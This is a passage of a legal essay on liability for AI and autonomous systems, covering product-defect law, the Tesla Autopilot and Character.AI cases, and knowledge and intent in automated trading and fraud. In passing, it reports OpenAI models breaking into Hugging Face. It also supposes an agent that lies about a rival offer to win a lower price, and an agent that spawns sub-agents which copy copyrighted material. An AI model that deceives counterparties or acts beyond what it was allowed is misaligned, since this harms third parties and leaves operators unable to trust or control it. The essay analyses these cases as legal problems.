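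Under this rule, a court has to decide whether the software was defective, which is difficult for a product that may respond differently to the same request. The court does not have to decide whether a software agent's output was the developer's act, or whether a careful person would have prevented it.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American law recognises three kinds of defect, which Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, takes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*:

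- **A manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design, such as badly fitted steering in one car out of thousands.
- **A design defect** is present in every unit. It exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- **A warning defect** exists if the product is not reasonably safe because the maker failed to warn about a foreseeable risk.

Courts use two main tests for design defects, and some states, including Florida, use both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The risk-utility test is close to the Hand formula for negligence, so liability for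 design defects is often less strict than the name "strict liability" suggests.

### Software that behaves differently each time

Software rarely has a manufacturing defect, because every copy is normally identical. A claimant might argue that the developer intended the software to make no mistakes, so that each mistake departs from the intended design. That argument would make the developer liable for every error, and courts are unlikely to accept it.

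Shrestha thinks the concept of a design defect is also a poor fit for AI that learns and exercises its own judgement, because the harm comes from human influence rather than human design. In Shrestha's view, courts would instead weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the decision. But a tendency to make a certain mistake is a property of the software, just as a tendency to skid is a property of a tyre. The developer chooses the training data, the behaviour to reward and the safeguards, and these are design choices even if nobody chose the particular output.

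In the Law Commission's example, a household robot injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Suppose 100 in every million such robots injure a child, and a £2 sensor would reduce this to 10. Fitting the sensor to a million robots would cost £2 million and prevent 90 injuries, or about £22,000 per injury prevented. Without the sensor, all the robots have a design defect, including the 999,900 that never hurt anyone. The infant's family does not need to know why their robot moved as it did, because the sensor would have prevented nine out of ten such injuries.

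The two tests may give different results once the sensor is fitted. If nobody knows how to prevent the remaining ten injuries, the robot probably passes the risk-utility test. It may still fail the consumer-expectation test, because parents do not expect a cleaning robot to injure their child.

English judges have disagreed about a similar problem. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a small proportion of donated blood carried hepatitis C, and for part of the period no test could detect it. The High Court held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and it did not matter that the infection was unavoidable. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the court held that an artificial hip was not defective, although part of it had fractured. The judge was willing to consider the product's benefits and whether the maker could have avoided the risk.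 The first approach would help the robot's last ten victims much more.

### Whether software is a product

The best-known American ruling on whether an AI system is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to it. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product.

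In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims continue. American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. Conway relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida court treated a ride-hailing app as a product because the claimant alleged that its design had distracted a driver. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and giving the characters human mannerisms.

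This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, whose design affects users mostly through words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but almost every output depends on some design choice. The distinction is easier to apply to an agent that sends instructions to other computers. When the trader's agent sent the carrier an instruction to collect the printers, the message served more to trigger an action than to convey an idea.

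Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that such early wins might give claimants false hope. The settlement also left open how far Google could be liable as the maker of a component. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* considers this issue important for companies whose models go into other companies' products.

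In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, including any component. The software in a car's brakes is therefore part of a product, but a downloaded program is probably not a product. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge thought that a disk containing a program counted as goods but the program alone did not. This distinction makes little sense as a safety rule, since the same program can do the same harm however it is supplied.

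The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce said in its January 2026 draft that it was unclear how the Act applied to computer systems, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, and the UK Human Rights Blog expects that the review may cover software. The blog calls the existing regime "qualified strict liability", because proving a defect can involve some of the same matters as proving negligence.

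### The European Union's new Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It does not cover information, such as the contents of an e-book, or free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Directive will apply to products that first go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive will continue to cover older ones.

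A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the product is presented, how it might foreseeably be used and misused, and its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe just by listing its possible side effects. A better product, such as a new model with fewer errors, does not by itself prove that an older one is defective.

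According to the Directive's recitals, which are its introductory notes, a company whose product can start to behave in ways nobody expected should still have to pay when that behaviour causes harm. The binding article is less strict, because it lists the effect of a product's later learning as only one of the circumstances a court must consider. A claimant would still have to show that the product was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

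Later learning also affects the manufacturer's defences. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has that control, so a developer that runs its model as a service will rarely have this defence. If learning or an update changes a product substantially, the Directive treats the result as a new product, which restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire.

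A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
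- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume causation. In especially complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulties despite disclosure need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. According to the recitals, such a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

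The family in the robot example would have a good claim under these rules. A cleaning robot that injures an infant has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, so the manufacturer would have to prove that it was not defective. The manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. But engineers already know that such robots sometimes misclassify objects, so this tendency was discoverable even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. Member states may also remove this defence, in some cases only for specific types of product.

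The Directive covers only harm suffered by natural persons. This includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. If a faulty program destroys a laptop that a freelance photographer uses both for work and at home, the Directive covers the laptop and the family photographs on it but not the clients' photographs. Financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone does not create liability under the Directive.

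The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped companies as well as consumers claim for some of these other losses. It would have made evidence about high-risk AI easier to obtain, and in some cases courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Without it, companies have to rely on national law, which varies between member states.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

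In 2025 a Florida jury decided whether Tesla's Autopilot was defective. Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver must keep paying attention. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

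The claimants argued that the car should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without crossing traffic, but the software allowed it on this two-lane road. The car checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, which some owners faked by wedging an orange into the wheel. A driver who ignored the alerts received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the trip that ended in the crash.

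Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause. He had neither read nor followed the warnings, and according to Tesla no car made in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that consumers in 2019 did not expect features that could have prevented it, and that a car which braked for obstacles outside its lane might also brake for imaginary ones and be hit from behind.

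The argument about imaginary obstacles is a reasonable objection to the braking theory, but not to blocking Autopilot on roads that Tesla itself said were unsuitable for it. Consumers' expectations also depend on marketing. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

Causation is the weakest part of the claimants' case. Without Autopilot, McGee might have watched the road because he knew that nothing else was steering, or he might have reached for his phone anyway, as drivers of ordinary cars do.

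The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set total compensation at $129 million, according to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's share was therefore about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the claimants.

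Under the European Directive, the manufacturer might have owed full compensation for the same crash, because a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. It could then have tried to recover part of the money from the driver. But the Directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts generally award much less for injuries.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to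 about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution caps punitive damages here at the amount of the compensation, which would make the total about $85 million.

The claimants in *Benavides* complained mainly about when the car let people use Autopilot and how it checked their attention, which were the same in every car of that design. So they did not need to attribute any particular decision by Autopilot to Tesla. Similarly, someone injured by an AI agent might do better to complain that it could take a dangerous action without confirmation than to explain why it took that action.

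### Vehicles that drive themselves in Britain

When a car drives itself, there may be no human driver to share the blame. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 therefore makes the car's insurer pay first. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, the insurer is liable for death, personal injury and most property damage. The injured person, who may be the car's own user, does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective, only that the car at least partly caused the accident.

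The insurer can then recover what it paid from anyone liable to the injured person, such as the manufacturer. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, who loses £80,000 but was 25% to blame. The insurer pays £60,000 and can try to recover it from the manufacturer by proving a defect or negligence. If it cannot prove either, it bears the loss and passes it on to motorists through their premiums. The cyclist is paid either way, and the difficult technical questions are left to the insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford experts.

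The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let the car start driving itself when this was inappropriate. The policy can also exclude or limit cover for an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software, or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Other victims would still receive compensation.

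The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 identifies who is responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives. Before the government authorises a vehicle, it must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive safely and legally without human control or monitoring. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which must keep the vehicle up to that standard and can face penalties for failing to do so. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when it properly requests this. The government has aimed to have the full scheme operating in the second half of 2027.

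Under the 2024 Act, an injured person still claims compensation from the insurer. The authorised entity is not automatically liable, so the insurer needs a separate legal ground to recover the money from the entity. Naming the entity in advance mainly stops a company from blaming its supplier or the person in the car for unsafe driving.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* uses the 2024 Act to illustrate how the law could classify AI agents by autonomy and allocate liability accordingly. An insurer-first rule would help the owner of the printers, who could claim £10,000 without proving anything about the agent. If one order in 100,000 went wrong and cost a stranger £10,000 on average, the insurance would cost about 10p an order before expenses. But insurers know much more about road accidents than about agents' mistakes. A car also has a registration number and can be in only one place, whereas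 an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent and change what they do overnight.

### Whom product liability leaves out

The owner of the printers has no claim under the European Directive if it is a company. A sole trader would have no claim either, because the printers were purely business stock. A private person whose furniture a warehouse misdirected might also have no claim, since the Directive covers damage to property and its destruction but does not mention misdelivery.

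American law does not exclude companies in this way. If a warehouse robot crushed the printers, the company that owned them could bring a product liability claim against the robot's manufacturer. But the claim generally requires an injury or damage to property other than the product itself. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected tort claims by companies that had chartered ships with defective turbines, because the turbines had damaged only themselves. So a business that loses money because a software agent places bad orders usually has to rely on its contract.

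Product liability also does not usually apply to an operator that only uses software. The operator neither made nor supplied the agent, so a person injured by its defects would have to claim from the developer or prove that the operator was negligent. However, the European Union Directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A retailer that built its own agent could therefore be strictly liable for injuries the agent caused, while a competitor that subscribed to the same kind of agent would not be. The subscriber might become liable if it substantially modified the agent without the developer's authorisation and then put it into service.

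A model that escapes during testing may also fall outside the Directive, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still under development. Even if both models had been on sale, Hugging Face could not have recovered its losses under the Directive, because it is a company and the Directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons.

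## Knowledge, intent and mistake when no human knew

A company in Hugging Face's position might sue under anti-hacking laws instead of product liability law, but anti-hacking laws generally require a guilty state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, lets some victims sue a person who *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorisation. If a software agent broke in and nobody told it to, there may be no such person. This is one of the difficulties in the 2026 suits over OpenAI's agents.

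Deceit, the tort of fraud, similarly requires a claimant to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to run steam trams, although it still needed official consent. The House of Lords held that this was not fraud because the directors honestly believed what they had said. In contract law, a party who knows that the other side is mistaken about the terms may be unable to enforce the deal.

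Suppose the trader's agent is bargaining for 200 printers, and the supplier wants £170 each. The agent replies that a competitor has offered them at £155, but it has invented that offer. The supplier matches the price and receives £3,000 less. Nobody at the trader or the developer told the agent to lie, and nobody read the message. A court may well treat the message as the trader's own statement, but that does not mean the trader knew it was false.

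A court could deal with this in four ways:

- ask what the programmer knew
- ask what the operator knew
- infer a purpose from the way the system works
- drop the mental element and apply an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have known or done.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its Quoter Program did about 98% of the market-making, which means constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users have someone to trade with. The program set its prices by checking other exchanges.

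B2C2 traded on Quoine's exchange with software that Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had designed almost alone. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run without any orders, so Boonen gave it a default price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether. The market rate at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The trades came about as follows:

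1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the necessary changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders.
2. Over the next six days, other users' trades used up most of the existing orders.
3. Two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software used the few remaining orders to calculate what it would cost them to repay, and concluded that their collateral was too small. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
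4. B2C2's software had also run short of orders to work from and had switched to its default price. Its offers became the cheapest ones left, and 13 trades went through at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin.

B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. The two customers did not have that much bitcoin, so their accounts went below zero. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because completed orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms.

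Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court may also set a contract aside if one party should have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), six buyers ordered 1,606 laser printers from a website at S$66 each when the correct price was S$3,854. They could not enforce the sale because they had known the price was an error. In *Quoine*, no human on either side knew about the trades until they were over.

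The trial judge thought that the relevant intention behind what a robot or trading program does is the programmer's, at the time they wrote the relevant part of the program. With a kitchen blender, by contrast, it is the intention of the person who puts in the ingredients and starts it.

Four of the five appeal judges broadly agreed, but they extended the period to the moment of the contract and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise, an operator could discover a mistake and leave the software running to profit from it. The majority then asked whether Boonen, when he set the default price, knew or had reason to know that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To know about this mistake in advance,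 he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The majority also thought that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2.

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought a court should ask whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen evidently saw this, because he emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave this email little weight because he had sent it after the trades. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them do not accept the risk of every obvious malfunction. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, because this would not have harmed any innocent third party.

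Mance has the better argument about knowledge. A human seller who received an offer of 250 times the going rate would consider what was happening in the market that day. The majority instead asked whether Boonen thought that every possible trade at that price would be a mistake, and a programmer can nearly always imagine some legitimate reason for an extraordinary price. The majority's stronger point is that the parties had chosen to trade automatically, without a chance to check each contract first. Undoing automated trades can also affect other people. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance's test is also easy to apply at 250 times the market rate, but it would be much harder to apply at one and a half times.

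### Programs that learn

The majority limited its approach to "deterministic" programs, which it defined as programs that always give the same output for the same input. It added that B2C2's software could not develop responses of its own. These are different properties, because a neural network can be deterministic and still surprise the people who built it. Investigating Boonen's state of mind made sense because he had personally chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin.

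The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) commented after the trial that the case might have been much harder if the computer itself had set the price limits. Suppose B2C2's program had learned from thousands of trades that buyers sometimes pay absurd prices when orders run out, and had started asking for 10 bitcoin at those times. That would look more like deliberate exploitation than Boonen's default price did, even though Boonen would have known less about it.

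Under the majority's approach, the buyers would probably lose again. They might win if Boonen should have expected the program to learn to do this, or if somebody at B2C2 noticed the pattern and let it continue. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the concern that businesses will rely unfairly on their software's unpredictability to avoid the rules on mistake, especially if no human intervenes before it acts. The majority's approach also gives operators a reason not to examine what their software does. Singapore law treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as knowledge, but not an ordinary lack of curiosity.

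Under Mance's approach, the court considers only the trade and the market, not how a program arrived at its price, which makes the approach easier to apply to software that learns. But it would work badly for deceit. If courts asked what a fully informed person would have thought, every false statement by software would be fraud, because such a person would know it was false. Mance was deciding only whether B2C2 could keep a windfall, and making a company give one back is much less severe than finding that it committed a fraud it knew nothing about.

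### Lying to a machine

In *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007), a human lied to get discounts that Renault approved automatically. The discounts were on new cars for members of the British Airline Pilots Association, who ordered through a company called FleetPro. In ten months FleetPro placed 217 orders, only three of them for people who qualified. Its sole director, Russell Thoms, had passed the other discounts on to brokers, who sold the cars to the public.

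Thoms emailed the orders with the pilots' discount code. A sales executive printed them, and an assistant typed the details into a computer, which processed the discount. Nobody at Renault UK consciously considered whether any particular order qualified, according to the judgment extracts in *Defrauding a machine* (2007). The defence therefore argued that there was no fraud, because Thoms had not lied to a human being.

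Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports that Judge Richard Seymour disagreed. He held that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant if the machine would have processed the transaction differently given the correct information. He also found that two Renault employees either understood what FleetPro was doing or had closed their eyes to it, but he did not accept this as a defence to fraud.

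*Defrauding a machine* found no reported American case on whether a machine can be defrauded. It suggests that the question may not arise in American criminal law, because many statutes make it a crime to use a computer in a scheme to defraud, whether or not the scheme deceives anyone. A civil claimant might still have to prove that the defendant's lie deceived somebody.

Seymour could do without a human victim's belief because, in deceit, belief mainly connects the lie to the loss, and a court can test that connection by asking what the computer would have done if given the truth. The court has no similar substitute for the liar's knowledge, because that knowledge distinguishes fraud from an honest mistake. If the printer supplier's own pricing software had accepted the story about a £155 offer, the supplier could still claim to have been deceived, but it would still have to prove that the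 trader was dishonest.

Renault still lost its claim for almost £700,000, because it had made some profit on every car and could not prove that it would have sold the cars for more without the fraud. Tettenborn points out that the court also refused to make FleetPro hand over its profits, because FleetPro did not owe Renault a fiduciary duty (a duty of loyalty). The printer supplier could also have difficulty proving a loss if the trader would have gone elsewhere rather than pay £170.

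### Finding a company's intention in its systems

Courts already have to decide what companies know and intend, although companies have no minds. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, courts have traditionally looked for a human who thought and acted on the company's behalf. This is difficult if the harm came from a routine that no individual fully understood.

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, proposes an alternative, "systems intentionality", under which a company's state of mind is apparent from the systems it actually uses, including its policies, working practices and automated tools. In Bant's example, someone who follows a cake recipe clearly intends to bake a cake. It makes no difference whether a person or a food processor beats the eggs, or what a helper is thinking. If the result is pancakes, the cook can claim a mistake but has to prove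 it. The claim becomes hard to believe if the cook keeps producing pancakes without changing the recipe.

A court could infer a company's intentions from its software's default settings, the safeguards it left out, and how it responded when the software caused harm. The company would have to prove that a harmful result was a malfunction. Bant's *Rethinking Public Responsibility* also considers applying this approach to governments, which are automating more of their core functions.

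The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, used similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college had removed two enrolment checks that helped protect students from exploitation. According to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, the judges unanimously held that the college had engaged in unconscionable conduct, which is unlawful under Australian consumer law, and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory.

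Justice Gordon reasoned that companies "think" and act through systems. Cheong counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting this reasoning. Justice Edelman took a similar but narrower approach. He would allow a court to attribute the actions of people or automated processes to a company if those actions arise from a system built with the authority of its senior people. Bant objects that executives could then escape by staying ignorant of a bad practice that everyone below them followed.

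Bant called the decision a landmark in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024), but accepted in the later article that the court's endorsement was partial. The case was about a statute on unconscionable conduct, so Australian courts may not apply the same reasoning to deceit or contracts. They have also yet to decide how it applies to an AI agent. English courts have even less guidance. Cheong finds that English company law has no stable framework for this kind of diffuse fault.

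The comparison with a recipe is also less convincing for AI agents. Bant argues that a company can be presumed to know the critical features of its system, because otherwise the system would work only by luck. This is reasonable for a recipe or a simple program, where somebody wrote each step. But developers can train an agent to work reliably without anyone knowing how it will carry out a task. A single invented offer from the trader's agent is therefore weak evidence of the trader's intent, though dozens would be much stronger evidence if the trader had the records and changed nothing.

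### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose objective standards instead. Where necessary, a court would presume that an AI program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. If a rule requires that a human acted knowingly, recklessly or on purpose, the court would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Like the European expert group, Ayres and Balkin do not think a business should be able to reduce its liability by replacing people with software.

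Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law ever requires a guilty mind. In American defamation law, public figures must prove actual malice because people might otherwise be afraid to join legitimate public debate. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) for requiring prosecutors to prove that a defendant had some awareness that their messages were threatening. Ayres and Balkin point out that an AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

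The companies that run these programs can fear lawsuits, though. A developer that had to pay for every careless falsehood about a politician might train its model to avoid politics altogether. Ayres and Balkin anticipate part of this objection, and correctly reply that the interests of listeners do not protect a human who defames someone with actual malice, that is, with a deliberate or reckless falsehood. But those interests may still justify protecting careless falsehoods, as American law does when a human makes them about a public figure.

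Ayres and Balkin's standard would not always favour claimants. Mark Walters, the radio host who sued over ChatGPT's false statement, would probably still have lost, because he had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. The standard would matter more in copyright cases, where wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 a work. A language model cannot infringe wilfully, so they would ask whether the people who designed and used it had acted reasonably.

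American tort law already presumes that a person intends a result they know is substantially certain to follow. A developer that expects its agent to misdirect 500 of 50 million orders knows that some owners will lose their goods. But the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would limit this rule to defendants who know that the harm will affect a particular person or a small group. Without that limit, the law would presume that anyone who built a large enough bridge intended the statistically predictable accidents.

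Agents have also become better at planning since 2024, and some scholars now think the law should take this into account. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, without giving the system legal status. This would help the supplier's claim, since the agent invented the rival offer to get a lower price, but the court would still need a reason to treat the agent's intention as the trader's.

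### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, want courts to use a system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A court would examine three traits:

- how the system pursues goals, as a substitute for intent
- how it predicts what will happen, as a substitute for foresight
- what safety features it has, as evidence of the standard of care.

The court would then draw a graph of how the developers, operators, users and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the humans and companies.

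In one example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not ask for the copying or know about it, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

The safety features are the most useful evidence here because people decided whether to include them. If the developer saw CreatorBot ignore copyright notices during testing and released it without a filter, the copyright owners would have a good argument that the developer was at fault. CreatorBot's persistence in pursuing its goal is weaker evidence. It may show that the developer rewarded CreatorBot for finishing tasks, but not that anybody wanted it to infringe copyright.

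Predictions are harder to assess. CreatorBot's records might include a note that the website owners would object to the copying. That would be good evidence that the developer could have made CreatorBot stop and ask the user. But if no human read the note, saying that the developer or the user foresaw this particular infringement would be misleading. Operational agency is therefore probably more useful for proving carelessness than for proving that somebody knew.

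### The supplier's £3,000

The four approaches give different answers to the supplier's claim for deceit, depending on how often the agent lied and who found out. In the last column of this table, a manager at the trader reads the agent's message, knows there is no rival offer, and accepts the lower price anyway.

| Approach | One lie that nobody reads | Lies in 40 of 100 negotiations that nobody reads | One lie that a manager reads |
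|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer's knowledge | Fails unless the developer knew that the agent invented offers | Same | Same |
| Operator's knowledge | Fails | Fails unless the trader deliberately avoided finding out | Succeeds |
| Purpose of the system | Probably fails | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| Objective standard of care | Succeeds if reasonable precautions would have prevented the lie | Probably succeeds | Succeeds |

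Even if the developer knew that its agent invented offers, the supplier might not be able to combine that knowledge with the trader's statement. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent praised a bungalow without knowing that it suffered from subsidence. The owner knew about the subsidence but not what the agent had said. The buyers' fraud claim failed because neither the owner nor the agent had been dishonest, and the court would not combine their states of mind. The supplier would do better to sue the developer for its own part in the lie.

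A court would probably require some human dishonesty before finding fraud, such as leaving the agent running after learning that it often lied. The supplier could also argue that *Derry v Peek*, read literally, makes it fraud to make a statement without believing it, and that nobody at the trader believed there was a rival offer because nobody had heard of it. But that reading would make every false statement by unsupervised software fraudulent, including an honest company's wrong delivery date.

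In England, the supplier may not need to prove deceit. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party that made a false statement of fact to obtain a contract must generally pay damages as if it had been fraudulent, unless it proves that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. The trader cannot prove this if none of its staff knew about the statement. The supplier could therefore recover its loss for even one false statement, provided the court treats the agent's message as the trader's own. This is stricter on the trader than the standard Ayres and Balkin propose, because careful supervision of the agent would not be a defence.

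An objective rule is easier to defend when the claimant only wants compensation. A finding of fraud can have further consequences, such as punitive damages in America or the loss of a contract term that would limit the trader's liability. These seem unfair if the trader was at most careless. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act creates both crimes and civil claims, and American courts generally give the same words the same meaning in both. If a judge accepted carelessness in place of intention so that a hacked company could recover its costs, careless operators of software could also become criminally liable.

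## Restitution of money and profits obtained by software

A supplier who sues over an offer that an AI agent invented usually has to argue about what the trader knew or how careful it was. Unjust enrichment claims often don't require either argument, because they depend mainly on where the money went.

Suppose a company's payroll program pays an employee £12,000 instead of £1,200, and nobody sees the payment before it leaves the bank. A court would ask the usual four questions:

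1. Did the employee gain? Yes, by £10,800, because £1,200 of the payment was wages.
2. Did the gain come at the company's expense? Yes, it came out of the company's account.
3. Is there a recognised reason why keeping it would be unjust? Probably, because the company paid by mistake.
4. Does the employee have a defence? Perhaps, if they have already spent some of the money.

The employee's innocence does not defeat the company's claim, and neither does the company's failure to test its program, because repayment only puts both of them back where they would have been if the program had worked. Requiring repayment is easier to justify than making a careful person pay damages, since the employee gives up only money they were never supposed to have.

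### Whose mistake counts when a program pays

The third question is the difficult one. According to vLex's *Kelly v Solari*, Angelo Solari insured his life for £200 and died in October 1840 without paying the premium due that September. An official of the insurer told two directors that the policy had lapsed, and one of them wrote "lapsed" on it in pencil. The directors later forgot this and paid Solari's widow.

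The company sued to recover the money, and in 1841 the Court of Exchequer held that such payments were recoverable. Alexi's *The recovery of money paid under mistake of fact* quotes Baron Parke's description of a mistaken payment as one made "upon the supposition that a specific fact is true". The payer could recover it however careless they had been, unless they meant the recipient to have the money whether or not the fact was true.

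A payroll program does not suppose anything, at least in the sense Parke had in mind. Looking for the person who made the payment, as Mr Justice Lynskey (1950) did in *Lloyds Bank Limited and The Honourable Cecily Kate Brooks*, does not help either. A wrong entry on a card had led a bank to credit Brooks with dividends on 4,000 shares that were not hers. Other bank records showed the true position, but Lynskey held that it was enough if "the hand that pays the money" was mistaken. The clerk who made up the ledger had believed the card, and there is no such clerk when a program makes up the ledger.

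A court could deal with this in at least three ways:

- **The operator's mistaken assumption.** The payroll manager assumed that the program was paying everyone the right amount, and this was false.
- **Absence of consent.** The company never agreed to give the employee £10,800.
- **A flawed legal basis.** The employment contract entitled the employee to £1,200, and nothing entitled them to the rest.

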